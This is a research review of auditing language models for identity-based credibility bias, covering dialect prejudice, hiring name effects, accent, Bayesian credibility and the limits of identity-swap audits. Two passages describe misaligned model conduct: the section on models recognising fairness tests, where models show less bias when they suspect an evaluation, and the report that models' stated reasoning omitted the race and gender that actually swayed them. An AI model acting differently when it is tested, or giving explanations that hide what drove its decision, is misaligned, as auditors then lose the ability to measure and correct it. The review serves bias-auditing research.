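The study covered twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The words most strongly linked to AAVE included "dirty", "lazy" and "ignorant". In invented trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the time when the tweet was in AAVE and 62.1 percent when it was in Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7 percent of the time for AAVE and 22.8 percent for Standard American English.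 The tweets did not indicate guilt in either dialect, so these results show prejudice about the speaker more clearly than a rating of professional tone does, though they do not directly show whether a model believes the speaker.

Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against non-standard writing did not explain the stereotypes. They tested this with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and with texts containing random errors. Their finding fits the audit of comment summaries, where added spelling mistakes had little effect. A later section takes up the harder question of whether two dialect versions express the same content.

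They also found that texts with more AAVE features evoked stronger stereotypes. This complicates Törnberg's comparison, because a name is one word while his dialect features run through the whole text. His two results may differ in size partly because the dialect texts contained more cues to identity.

### Did training overcorrect for names?

Bias is easy to see when a model scores Lakisha below Emily for the same application. Törnberg suggests that developers therefore trained models so hard against name bias in hiring that they now slightly favor minority names, but left less visible biases alone. He points out that minority names raised hireability while many stereotyped judgments of character remained. For example, Black names lowered ratings of self-discipline in 18 of 19 models, significantly in seven. Unlike minority names, dialect lowered hireability.

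Arab names gained most in hireability (0.076, significant in 12 models), Black and Asian names gained about 0.03, and Hispanic names gained nothing. This pattern fits less well with training against the most familiar test, which should have helped Black names most because hiring audits since Bertrand and Mullainathan have concentrated on them. Intelligence ratings also improved. For Asian, Arab and Hispanic names alike, 17 of the 19 models rated the person as more intelligent than someone with a white name.

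Törnberg tested only finished models. A direct test of his account would compare each model before and after the training that teaches it to follow instructions and avoid offence. If he is right, this training should raise the hireability of minority names and barely change the dialect gap. To show that hiring examples in particular caused the change, a developer would also have to repeat the training without them.

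Hofmann and colleagues made a similar comparison between two older models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the words GPT-3.5 used when asked openly about African Americans were much more favourable than GPT-3's (1.05 against 0.22), while the words it linked to AAVE were hardly different (−1.03 against −1.15). The gap between open and hidden attitudes therefore grew because the open ones improved. This supports Törnberg's idea, but the comparison concerns stereotypes rather than hiring, and the two models probably differed in more than this training. The contrast between open and hidden attitudes may also not hold for all models, since *Aligning to What?* reports that every model it tested was unfavourable to African Americans in the open setting too.

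Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared models by release date. They gave 14 models matched pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real job postings, one applicant per request. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results lose statistical significance after a strict correction for multiple tests.

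The later results agree with Törnberg's, but the claim of a reversal depends on a single early model, GPT-3.5. That model had already been trained on human feedback, so such training alone does not remove a preference for white names. If training caused the reversal, something more specific must have changed later. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender, so overcorrection may already be fading in some models. The tilt in hiring also appears outside American settings. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* describes five models that favoured women's names on Japanese résumés, even when instructed to disregard name and gender.

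In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate matched tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. Telling the models which tweet was in African American Vernacular English widened the gap in ratings. This counts against the simplest version of Törnberg's account, in which training suppresses whatever bias an auditor can easily see, because the label should then have narrowed the gap. Perhaps developers trained against bias in particular tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, and the effect did not extend to other visible signs of race.

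### Accent and perceived gender in speech models

Some models process speech directly, without transcribing it first, so they receive a speaker's accent as well as the words. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether accent changes the help a speaker gets. They used voice cloning to produce 40 questions in six accents and in male and female voices, with and without hesitations, and collected 2,880 replies from three models. Another model rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and also rated how capable the reply implied the speaker was.

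Accent had no significant effect on either rating overall (p = 0.33 for helpfulness). Women with Eastern European accents got the least helpful replies, averaging 3.15, and women with southern British accents got the most helpful, averaging 3.62. Eighteen people who ranked replies without knowing the accent placed replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below replies to American accents. Replies were about equally polite across accents, and the weaker ones were mostly short and generic.

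The evidence about accents is limited because each combination of accent and gender had only one speaker. The Eastern European woman may have had some other vocal quality that affected the models, much as one name can produce different results from others in its group. The experiment also measured how well the models served speakers, not how much they trusted them. Auditing a model for a hearing that collects spoken testimony would need a different test, in which the model summarises or rates the same statement in several voices.

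### Realistic surroundings

Most audits of names give the model little besides the text and the signal. Karvonen and Marks found that this can hide an effect. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models they tested showed almost no racial or gender gap in whom they would interview. When the researchers kept that instruction but added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all their tests, the largest gaps were about 12 points, always in favour of Black or female applicants.

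The company description the researchers used most came from Meta and praised diversity, which could have explained the direction of the gap. But the gap stayed about the same size when they removed the passages about diversity. It disappeared when they asked the models to reason before answering, then returned when they added that only the top 10 percent of applicants should pass. None of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's identity changed. An auditor who reads only a model's explanations will therefore miss effects that swapping identities reveals.

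Realistic use also includes comparing texts. Kondapally and colleagues found that the models' ratings of AAVE and Standard American English tweets differed more when both appeared in the same prompt than when each appeared alone. This provides some evidence about batches that single-text audits lack, though the ratings concerned traits rather than credibility and all three models date from 2024. The finding is also relevant to Törnberg's dialect results, because he presented texts in mixed batches of ten.

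In a real application, the name comes with other clues to identity. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) notes that wording and style in authentic résumés may vary between groups, which could amplify bias. A public comment probably contains more of these clues than a résumé, because its writer has more room to choose words.

### Models that recognise a fairness test

Models may also behave differently because they notice the audit. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that leading models can often recognise when they are being evaluated. Audits of human employers face the same problem. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) cites evidence that repeated exposure to unusual identity signals can change employers' behaviour and so reduce the discrimination researchers measure.

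The closest experiment on language models is in *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how a model's own values distort its answers. Adding a note to every prompt that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all the models. Without the note, most models gave little sign of suspecting a test. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published the same experiment for speakers' identities, so it is unknown whether identity-swap audits underestimate bias because models suspect a test.

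Models could easily recognize an identity-swap test. In each round of Törnberg's names experiment, a model received 30 pairs of introductions, and the two in each pair differed only in the name. If both appeared in the same prompt, the purpose would have been obvious. His dialect batches would have contained only one or two matched pairs on average, and a difference in grammar is less conspicuous than a swapped name. Recognition could therefore explain part of the contrast between his names and dialect results, even without any special training on hiring. It cannot fully explain the tilt toward minority names, because Gao and colleagues found a similar tilt when models saw one applicant at a time.

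Karvonen and Marks found gaps only after adding realistic details to their prompts, possibly because the details made the models less likely to recognise a test. But the details also changed the task, so the experiment does not show which change produced the gaps. An auditor could test this by running both the bare and the realistic prompts with and without a note saying that they are part of an evaluation. If the note closes the gap in the realistic version, the bare audit has probably been measuring how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

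### Choosing the signals

Auditors should start with the identity signals that the system receives in use. For public comments, these are usually a signature, perhaps a job or an organisation, and the writing itself. An audit that varies only names would miss the signal with the largest known effect.

Each group needs many names, because the sixteen used in the audit of comment summaries were too few to settle questions of race and gender. Before the main test, the auditor can ask people and the model what age, class and ethnicity each name suggests, then drop or match names until the groups differ only in ethnicity. The auditor also needs a similar variety of job titles, and should vary status and relevant expertise separately.

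When an audit uses dialect as the signal, speakers of that dialect should write or check the texts, which should cover subjects the system will handle in practice. Including a second non-standard dialect helps to distinguish prejudice against one group from a preference for standard English. The outcome measured matters as much as the signal, and asking how likely the described events are to have happened is better than asking whether the writer sounds professional.

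Auditors also need to test signals together, because a real letter may carry a name, a job and a dialect at once. If Törnberg's two effects on hireability simply added up, a writer with a Black name who used AAVE would score about 0.27 lower. But the name might matter less once the dialect has already suggested the writer's race, or the combination might make a model respond more carefully. Auditors can distinguish these possibilities only by testing every combination of name and dialect.

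## When a speaker's identity may rightly affect credibility

A swap effect shows that a signature changed a system's output, but not that the change was unfair. People sensibly believe some speakers more than others. If two people write that a hospital ward was short of nurses last winter, a reader should give more weight to the one who worked there than to the one who has never been inside the building.

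### The argument behind the audit

The argument that every swap effect is an injustice has three premises:

1. The same words carry the same evidence.
2. The same evidence deserves the same credibility.
3. The system gave the same words different credibility depending on who signed them.

If all three are true, the difference in credibility is unwarranted.

The second premise is hard to deny as a claim about accuracy, though it faces a moral objection in the dispute over group statistics. Whether the third premise holds depends on what the audit measured, since similarity scores and agreement ratings measure credibility only roughly.

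A speaker's identity can rightly affect credibility when the reader cannot check a claim. The evidence for the claim is then that a particular person made it, and people differ in competence, sincerity and access to the facts. A chemist can recognise a solvent by its smell when a passer-by can't. A power company has a motive to exaggerate when it writes that a new filter would bankrupt it. If it writes that the filter is cheap, it is speaking against its own interest, so its statement is better evidence than the same statement from an environmental group.

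Bayes' rule shows how much the speaker matters:

odds after = odds before × P(speaker says it | it is true) / P(speaker says it | it is false).

Suppose a speaker is right with probability r, whether the claim is true or false. The fraction is then r / (1 − r), which is 4 for someone who is right 80 percent of the time and about 2.3 for someone who is right 70 percent of the time. If the claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, a reader should give it a probability of 0.8 after hearing it from the first speaker and 0.7 from the second.

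### Warranted and unwarranted parts of a swap effect

Suppose a system gives the first speaker's claim a probability of 0.8 and the second speaker's a probability of 0.6. The swap effect is 0.2. Half of it is a warranted difference, because the first speaker really is more reliable, and the other half is a credibility deficit for the second speaker. Writing c for the credibility a speaker receives and r for the speaker's reliability, the general formula at even prior odds is

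c(a) − c(b) = [r(a) − r(b)] + [c(a) − r(a)] + [r(b) − c(b)].

The first bracket is the warranted difference, the second is a's credibility excess, and the third is b's credibility deficit. An audit measures only the left-hand side, and different combinations of these three terms can produce the same number.

| Credibility of A (right 80%) | Credibility of B (right 70%) | Swap effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
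| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | B has a deficit of 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Both have a deficit of 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | A has a deficit of 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | B has an excess of 0.1 |

A system can therefore treat a speaker unjustly even when the swap effect is zero. If A belongs to a group that people often disbelieve, a system that gives both speakers 0.7 gives A less credibility than A has earned, and the audit does not detect this.

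The warranted difference also depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with. If the claim had a 20 percent chance of being true, A's word should raise that chance to 50 percent and B's to about 37 percent, a difference of 13 points. If the claim had a 95 percent chance, the difference shrinks to about one point. An auditor therefore cannot apply one permitted swap effect for a pair of speakers to every text.

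Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, tested models in a game where the speaker's reliability is known to the researchers. One urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue. The model sees a chip drawn from one of the urns, and a simulated participant then reports the colour of a second chip from the same urn. Before guessing which urn it is, the model estimates how reliable the participant is. Every participant is truthful 80 percent of the time, but the model is not told this. Only the description of the participant changes, for example from "a white male professor" to "a Black male professor".

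Models often put a speaker's reliability at exactly 0.5, which makes the speaker's report uninformative. Suppose 70 percent of the chips in the red urn are red and 70 percent of those in the blue urn are blue. If someone who is right 80 percent of the time reports that a drawn chip is red, the odds that it came from the red urn should be multiplied by 0.62 / 0.38, or about 1.6. At a reliability of 0.5, the report leaves the odds unchanged.

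With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Luna set aside reports in this way in 46 percent of sessions with Black participants and 9 percent of those with white participants. In the other sessions, it trusted Black participants slightly more than white participants (0.85 against 0.81). Across all sessions, reliability averaged 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white participants.

For the two male professors, the opposing effects cancelled out. Both averaged 0.77, although the model set aside the Black professor's report in 8 of 30 sessions (27 percent) and the white professor's in 3 of 30 (10 percent). Chance could produce a gap that size, but the case shows how an average can mislead. An agency that runs its tool once gets a single result, in which a person's report may be given no weight.

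The pattern does not hold for every model. GPT-5.6 Terra set aside white participants' reports slightly more often than Black participants', and Claude Opus 5 never set aside anyone's.

The credibility a speaker deserves in the game could depend on their actual reliability or on the reliability a reader has evidence for. These differ in Fricker's example of Columbo, who is more capable than the suspects have reason to think. The Black and white professors deserve equal credibility by either standard, because they are equally reliable in the game and race is no evidence about whether someone reports a chip's colour truthfully. A professor and a schoolchild are also equally reliable in the game, but a model could reasonably treat the professor as likely to be more careful.

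### Facts, arguments and preferences

A speaker's reliability matters more for some contributions than for others. Suppose a street vendor writes to an agency about a draft rule on portable generators. She reports that three people at her market had headaches every day last July. She argues that the rule would miss most of the fumes because it exempts small generators, which are the ones that run all day. She also says she would rather pay for a cleaner generator than breathe the fumes.

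Her account of the headaches is a report of fact, and the agency has to decide whether to believe her. Auditors should expect a swap effect equal to the warranted difference in credibility. Her name has no bearing on whether she saw people with headaches, so changing it from Mary Miller to Blanca Rodriguez should have an effect close to zero. Changing her job to financial analyst should make the report somewhat less credible, because an analyst is less likely to have been at the market every day.

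Her criticism of the exemption is an argument. An official can read the rule and check whether her conclusion follows. After that, the author's identity adds nothing, so the swap effect should be zero. However, the argument relies on the claim that small generators run all day, which is a report of fact. Scientific manuscripts also combine arguments with reports of fact.

Readers who lack the time or skill to check an argument may reasonably use the author's expertise as a guide. More capable readers have less reason to do so. To test whether a system needs this guide, an auditor can supply independent evidence for the argument's factual premises and repeat the identity swap. If changing the author's job still changes the system's assessment, the system is relying on status when it could have checked the reasoning.

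The vendor's willingness to pay is a preference, and she knows her own preferences best. Even if she judges the rule's effects poorly, a consultation meant to find out what people want may need to give her view the same weight as anyone else's, much as elections count ill-informed citizens' votes in full. An audit should then expect no swap effect, however much the speakers differ in reliability. Identity may still matter if it shows who the rule would affect. A consultation about one market could reasonably give extra weight to people who work there, so the auditor should state each person's stake in the decision and keep it constant across swaps.

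| Use of the contribution | What may affect its weight | Expected swap effect |
|---|---|---|
| Report of fact | Competence, sincerity, access | The warranted difference |
| Argument | The quality of the reasons | Zero, apart from facts the reader cannot check |
| Preference or interest | Perhaps the person's stake | Zero between people with equal stakes |

Summarising a single letter is a different task, because the system only has to report what the person wrote and an official then judges it. A faithful summary should include doubtful claims as well as well-supported ones, so a difference in reliability does not justify the less faithful summaries that Kim and colleagues reported for street vendors. At most, it could justify telling the official who the speaker is. Reliability becomes relevant again when a system condenses thousands of letters into a few pages, because it has to choose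 what to include.

### Whether group statistics may count

Sometimes a system knows only that a speaker belongs to a certain group. Suppose people in one group are right 80 percent of the time about some kind of event and people in another are right 70 percent of the time. The evidential case for using those rates is that they indicate how likely each report is to be true, so a system that ignores them will be less accurate.

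Ignoring the groups may reduce accuracy only slightly, though. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the probability assigned to a report and the outcome, which is 1 if the report was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the two groups are equally large, using their separate rates gives an average error of 0.185, and using 0.75 for everyone gives 0.1875, an increase of a little over 1 percent. Better evidence about the individual, such as whether she was present, would usually make this difference even smaller.

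The recorded rates may also be wrong. Suppose both groups are right 80 percent of the time, but inspectors investigate one group's complaints more thoroughly. They confirm 90 percent of that group's true complaints and 60 percent of the other's. The first group's recorded rate will then be 72 percent, and the second's only 48 percent. A system trained on those records would rate the second group as less reliable because inspectors investigated its complaints less thoroughly.

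It is also unclear which group to use. The vendor is a woman, an immigrant, a twenty-year resident of the neighbourhood and perhaps a former electrician, and each description could give a different rate. A group's rate on one subject also does not apply to every other subject. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, a study of how models respond to news sites, note that a source may be credible about some claims and much less so about others.

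Another objection is that a group's base rate of 70 percent is the same whether a member's report is true or false, so it cannot distinguish between the two. But this would also rule out a witness's own record of being right 70 percent of the time, which nearly everyone accepts as relevant. A better objection is that members of a group differ in reliability. If half are right 90 percent of the time and half only 50 percent, the average of 70 percent is accurate, but applying it to everyone gives the more reliable half a credibility deficit of 0.2 because of other people's errors.

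The moral objections begin from that unfairness. People cannot control how reliable other members of their race or gender are, and if every institution uses the same statistic, the same people lose credibility everywhere. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), which applies Fricker's account to what AI systems report about themselves, describes the injustice as discounting testimony because of the speaker's category, however coherent or plausible the testimony is. That description fits a system that discounts what every vendor says on every subject, but it fits less well when the category is evidence about the claim, as a nurse's job is when she describes conditions on her ward.

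Some philosophers, including Rima Basu and Sarah Moss, defend moral encroachment, the view that the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence is needed to justify it. Statistical evidence strong enough to justify doubting a weather forecast might then be too weak to justify doubting a woman's account of an assault. This conflicts with the second premise of the audit's argument, because two claims with equally strong evidence could deserve different treatment. Critics reply that moral stakes should affect how people act on a belief but not the probability they assign to it.

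The designer of an aggregation system can avoid taking sides, since a rule can forbid the system to use a statistic without denying that it is predictive. American employment law, for example, bars employers from rejecting applicants because of generalisations about their race or sex, even accurate ones. For signals of race and gender, an audit of factual reports should normally treat the warranted difference in credibility as zero, because the statistics are rarely trustworthy, add little accuracy and lead to errors that harm people who did not make them. A job that gave someone access to the facts can justify a difference, because it is evidence of what that individual could have known.

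### What marginalised speakers may know

Feminist philosophers including Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed standpoint theory in the 1980s. According to the theory, people with less social power can sometimes understand parts of society better than people with more. A domestic worker has to learn how her employer's household works to keep her job, while her employer can ignore how she lives. Most standpoint theorists add that this understanding comes from reflecting on the experience, often with others, and not automatically from belonging to a group.

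If so, the warranted difference in credibility sometimes favours the lower-status speaker. Suppose vendors are right 80 percent of the time about how inspectors enforce permit rules, and financial analysts are right 70 percent of the time. A system that assigns both groups a credibility of 0.7 on this subject would pass an audit that expects no swap effect, but it would give the vendors a credibility deficit. The vendors' better record here is no reason to trust them more on an unrelated subject such as atmospheric chemistry.

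An audit can separate competence from prestige by testing two subjects. The tester would attribute reports about permit enforcement to vendors and to analysts, then do the same with reports about bond prices. A system that responds to competence should favour the vendors on permit enforcement and the analysts on bond prices. One that favours analysts on both is probably responding to prestige.

A listener can also discount what a group knows without doubting any particular fact. Picinali (2025), in *Epistemic Injustice in the Criminal Trial*, discusses cases where a party's argument about what a piece of evidence means draws on knowledge the party has as a member of a social group. If a judge or juror ignores that knowledge out of prejudice, the argument gets less credibility than it deserves and the party cannot take part in the trial effectively. In a public consultation, a vendor might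 explain that an empty complaints file shows fear of the inspectors. An analyst, or a model trained mostly on official documents, might conclude from the same file that nobody has a grievance.

### How models weigh sources

Audits of sources show whether models give more credibility to sources that deserve it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, place or product that disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. They attributed the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, individuals or social media users, and measured how much the attributions changed the probability of an answer. If a model chose the first table's answer with probability 0.5 without sources and 0.6 with them, its preference for the first source was 0.1.

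The models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. This is reasonable for a date of birth, since a civil registry keeps the records. A person's age, gender and academic title had weak effects, with most models favouring women, older people and people with titles. Schuster and colleagues hold that no ranking of sources, including the models', is right in every context, and that marginalised individuals can be more credible than institutions, for example about matters shaped by race or gender.

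The ranking reversed when the same social media user's table appeared twice, with all 13 models preferring its answer to the government's. Showing the same table again adds no evidence, so no theory of how much credibility speakers deserve can justify the change. A system that reads public comments has many opportunities to make this mistake because form letters are common among them.

Asking a model whom it trusts is a poor substitute for testing it. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference was the opposite of their preference when choosing between facts.

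Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models already rank sources before developers train them to act as assistants. A wrong answer credited to a professor who specialises in the topic swayed every such model more than one credited to an unreliable speaker. Later training changed the strength of these preferences but kept their order. The ranking therefore seems to come from the models' initial training text, which may contain both good evidence about expertise and old prejudices.

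Models were much worse at telling apart sources of the same kind. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told them a news site's answer and asked again. They used 132 real sites with published reliability ratings. The size of a model's revision had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. When a more reliable and a less reliable site made the same claim, the models revised more for the reliable one in 51 or 52 percent of pairs, barely better than chance.

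A model may misjudge which sites are reliable, or it may judge them correctly but fail to use that judgement, and these two problems call for different repairs. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site before answering, the ratings correlated with the published ones at 0.41, so the models could judge reliability to some extent. Their revisions correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, which suggests that they used those judgements only partly. The researchers also surveyed 299 American users of language models, most of whom agreed that a model should revise its answer more for a more reliable source.

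Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, compared models with people on statements that nobody could check. Obscure sentences, such as one about exploring "the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy", were attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had already rated the sentences for credibility on a seven-point scale, giving the scientist an average of 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the same sentences twice, once in their own voice and once in the role of one of the original participants. The spiritual leader scored higher in ten of the twelve sets of ratings, and there was practically no difference in the other two.

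Guan then wrote two equally meaningless sentences in the vocabulary of physics. This time the scientist was rated higher in ten of the twelve combinations, mainly because the spiritual leader's ratings fell in every combination. The scientist's ratings rose only a little. The models seem to give higher ratings to speakers who sound the way people in their role usually sound. Guan used only two sentences of each type, so the study shows that the reversal can happen but not how common it is.

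Both the people and the models were wrong about these sentences, because a meaningless statement deserves the same belief whoever says it. But giving people more credibility for speaking as their role suggests could harm those who don't. A street vendor who has studied air chemistry, for example, might lose credibility for writing like a chemist. Germani and Spitale's models similarly gave less credibility to opinions that seemed unusual for the author's nationality.

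### Measuring credibility against what a speaker deserves

An audit that compares two identities shows only that they differ. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose comparing each speaker with an ideal instead. For testimony, the ideal is that credibility matches reliability, and the deficit is

Δ = |r − c|.

A speaker who is right 70 percent of the time but receives a credibility of 0.6 has a deficit of 0.1. This calculation doesn't require a second speaker, so unlike an identity swap, it can detect a system that underrates everyone equally.

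The vertical bars discard the sign, however. Someone with a reliability of 0.7 gets a score of 0.1 whether the system assigns them a credibility of 0.6 or 0.8. Quaresmini and colleagues leave credibility excess to future work. Using r − c without the bars would at least distinguish deficits, which would be positive, from excesses, which would be negative.

Whether giving one speaker excess credibility lowers another's depends on the question. It does in a criminal trial, where the defendant is either guilty or innocent. Picinali contrasts this with a historian who hears one survivor blame a war on state X and another blame state Y. The historian could raise the probability of the first account from 0.5 to 0.6 and leave the second at 0.2, because the probability of other explanations can fall instead. Similarly, if two public comments disagree about whether a rule would raise prices, believing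 one more means believing the other less, but this isn't necessarily so if they propose different causes for a price rise.

Quaresmini and colleagues borrow measures of economic inequality, such as the Gini index, to describe how unfairness is spread across a population. The Gini index is zero when everyone has the same amount and rises as a few people hold more. Their framework lets an auditor apply such measures to credibility itself, but this can give the wrong answer. If speakers with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 receive exactly those credibilities, the index is about 0.03. If both receive 0.6, it falls to zero, although each now has a deficit. The index is therefore more useful when applied to the deficits. A simulation in the paper tracks how attention and opinions spread among 100 imaginary users of a platform, so it illustrates the inequality measures but does not test the comparison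 between credibility and reliability.

The main difficulty is finding r. In the urn game, the researchers set it, so the calculation is exact, but how the result applies to real letters remains open. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a score that combines several published ratings of news sites. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models judge news sources from their brands, cautions that its rating service is contested and centred on the English-speaking world. It treats the ratings as one professional standard, not as the truth. Private citizens who write to an agency have no such ratings. An auditor could check a sample of their factual claims, at some expense, or build records of who has been right before.

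A biased estimate of r can make a biased system look fair. In the inspector example, a group whose complaints were true 80 percent of the time had a recorded rate of 48 percent. A system that assigned the group's complaints a credibility of 0.48 would have a measured deficit of zero but a true deficit of 0.32. Quaresmini and colleagues acknowledge that a poor proxy can obscure the harm it is supposed to reveal. An auditor can reduce this risk by having investigators check a random sample of claims from every group equally thoroughly, without knowing who made them.

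An auditor can check how a system judges arguments without estimating each author's reliability. Experts can judge the reasoning without seeing who wrote it, and the auditor can compare their judgements with the system's. For preferences, the correct weights depend on the purpose of the consultation. If everyone's view is supposed to count equally, the auditor can calculate each departure from equal weight without knowing how often anyone has been right.

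It may still be impossible to prove that a particular person suffered testimonial injustice, because that requires showing that prejudice caused the credibility deficit. Picinali discusses an argument to this effect by Arcila-Valenzuela and Páez, who accept that studies can find unequal credibility across a population. An identity swap can show that changing the signature changed the output even for a single letter, but not whether prejudice explains the change.

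## When identity and content cannot be separated

An identity swap isolates the effect of a signature only if nothing else about the testimony changes. Some testimony is entangled, meaning that changing the speaker's identity also changes what the text means, how plausible it is or what evidence it carries. Entangled testimony is common in public consultations, since people often write to an agency because a rule affects them differently from other people.

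### Four kinds of entanglement

Changing the signature on a text can make the text harder to believe. "I have inspected more than two hundred boilers" is unremarkable from a heating engineer but surprising from a florist. Suppose it is true of 60 percent of heating engineers and one florist in a thousand, and that people are a hundred times as likely to write it if it is true of them as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sentence is true is about 0.99 if the engineer wrote it and 0.09 if the florist did. A system with no prejudice would therefore show a swap effect of about 90 percentage points.

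Other texts become false under a new identity, or refer to something else. "As a wheelchair user, I cannot enter this station" is evidence that the station lacks step-free access. If the tester replaces "wheelchair user" with "cyclist", the sentence is probably false and no longer evidence about step-free access. Changing only the name at the bottom avoids this problem, but it doesn't vary the disability, which may be what attracts the prejudice. Words such as "we" can also change their reference. In "We fished this river before the dam", "we" refers to different people depending on whether a tribal elder or a property developer signs the text.

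Sometimes the wording of testimony signals the speaker's identity. In AAVE, "The inspector be closing the gate early" means that he does so habitually. A translator who writes "The inspector is closing the gate early" changes a complaint about a pattern into a report of one occasion, and an audit that used this pair would mistake the effect of a difference in content for an effect of dialect. Translation errors probably did not produce the main finding of Hofmann and colleagues, since it also appeared in their unmatched tweets, but neither the matched nor the unmatched tweets are guaranteed to express the same content in both dialects.

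In the fourth kind of case, the text means the same after the swap, but mostly members of one group hold the view it expresses. "Bus drivers should wait until a wheelchair is locked in place" means the same whoever signs it. Identity and content are still linked, because wheelchair users are far more likely than others to make the point.

### Swaps that should change the answer

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call a swap that should change the answer an asymmetric counterfactual. They studied classifiers that flag toxic comments on the internet. One classifier put the chance that "Some people are gay" is toxic at 98 percent and the chance that "Some people are straight" is toxic at 2 percent. To rule out such differences, Garg and colleagues required that

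|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every comment x and every version x′ with a different identity word, where f is the predicted probability of toxicity and ε is a small tolerance. Their swaps change the group that a comment mentions, not its author, but the same reasoning applies to signatures.

The equal-scores requirement suits "Some people are gay" but not "That's so gay", because people use the latter as an insult and don't use "That's so straight" that way. A classifier that correctly rates "That's so gay" as more toxic than "That's so straight" fails the test. Garg and colleagues give "black power" and "white power" as another pair that should not receive equal scores.

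An audit that counts any score change after an identity swap as bias will give false alarms when identity properly affects the score. Suppose an audit has 100 pairs of texts. The correct scores are equal in 70 pairs and differ by 20 points in the other 30, always in the same direction. A perfect system will show an average swap effect of 6 points, which an auditor who expects zero will report as bias. A system that ignores identity will pass, even though it gets the difference wrong by 20 points in 30 pairs. The auditor should instead subtract the difference between the correct scores from each pair's swap effect. Someone has to decide what that difference is, preferably before seeing the results, and reasonable people will disagree.

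Garg and colleagues also trained a classifier to pass the simpler test by penalizing any difference in its output for paired comments. At its strongest setting, the penalty cut the average gap from 0.140 to 0.002 on nontoxic comments and from 0.241 to 0.004 on toxic ones. But the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. It caught 20 that the original had missed, none of them asymmetric. These changes were not apparent from a standard measure of overall accuracy, which stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every version they trained.

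The count of 27 depends on one person's judgement, and the other 56 new errors need a different explanation. Still, one would expect this pattern if the identity word was part of what made those comments toxic.

To avoid asymmetric pairs, the researchers concentrated on short, nontoxic comments, reasoning that attacks on vulnerable groups are more common among toxic ones. They also tried applying the penalty only to nontoxic comments during training. The average gap on toxic comments still fell to 0.029, because the model had learned to treat identity words almost interchangeably. Auditors of testimony cannot sort texts even this roughly, because no label identifies the letters whose credibility depends on their author.

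### Testimony lost in redaction

Auditors can also rewrite entangled texts or leave them out. Before adding new signatures to public comments, Kim and colleagues removed names, jobs, family roles, racial and ethnic terms, ages, military service and identifiable places. When a reference to identity was part of the argument, a language model rephrased it, so a watershed's name might become "the local watershed". The researchers' rules excluded comments that would lose their argument if redacted, no longer made sense after redaction, or still needed correction after three rounds.

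These rules prevent a letter from contradicting its new signature, but they also favor comments that depend little on who wrote them. In an invented example, a patient writes, "I have dialysis three mornings a week, and on smoky days I can't walk to the clinic." A redactor might turn this first-hand report into a general remark, such as "Smoke can make it difficult for some people to reach medical care." Attributing the remark to a street vendor and then to a financial analyst tests how a model treats general remarks, which may differ from how it treats the original report.

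Excluding entangled comments could hide a large effect. Suppose a fifth of the comments in a docket are entangled, and a model's summaries lose 10 percent of the content of those comments when a vendor signs them but only 1 percent of the rest. The average loss is 2.8 percent, but an audit that excludes every entangled comment would measure a loss of 1 percent. The exclusion could also make the effect look larger than it is, if models take more care with personal testimony. The small occupation gap that Kim and colleagues found is compatible with either bias, because their audit provides the least evidence about testimony that depends on who the speaker is.

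Comments from organisations raise the same difficulty. Kim and colleagues planned to exclude these comments but could not reliably identify them automatically, so they kept them and removed the organisations' names, including tribal affiliations. A tribe's comment on environmental reviews may rest on treaty rights, and without the affiliation the reader cannot tell whose rights they are.

Kim and colleagues' exploratory analyses include a comparison of heavily and lightly redacted comments. This can show whether the swap effect grows with the amount of identity information removed, but only for comments that remained in the sample after redaction. They also suggest that their estimates may be a lower bound, because real comments often mention affiliations and cultural background throughout. Auditors could make the selection easier to judge by publishing how many comments they excluded because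 identity and content could not be separated, and what those comments were about.

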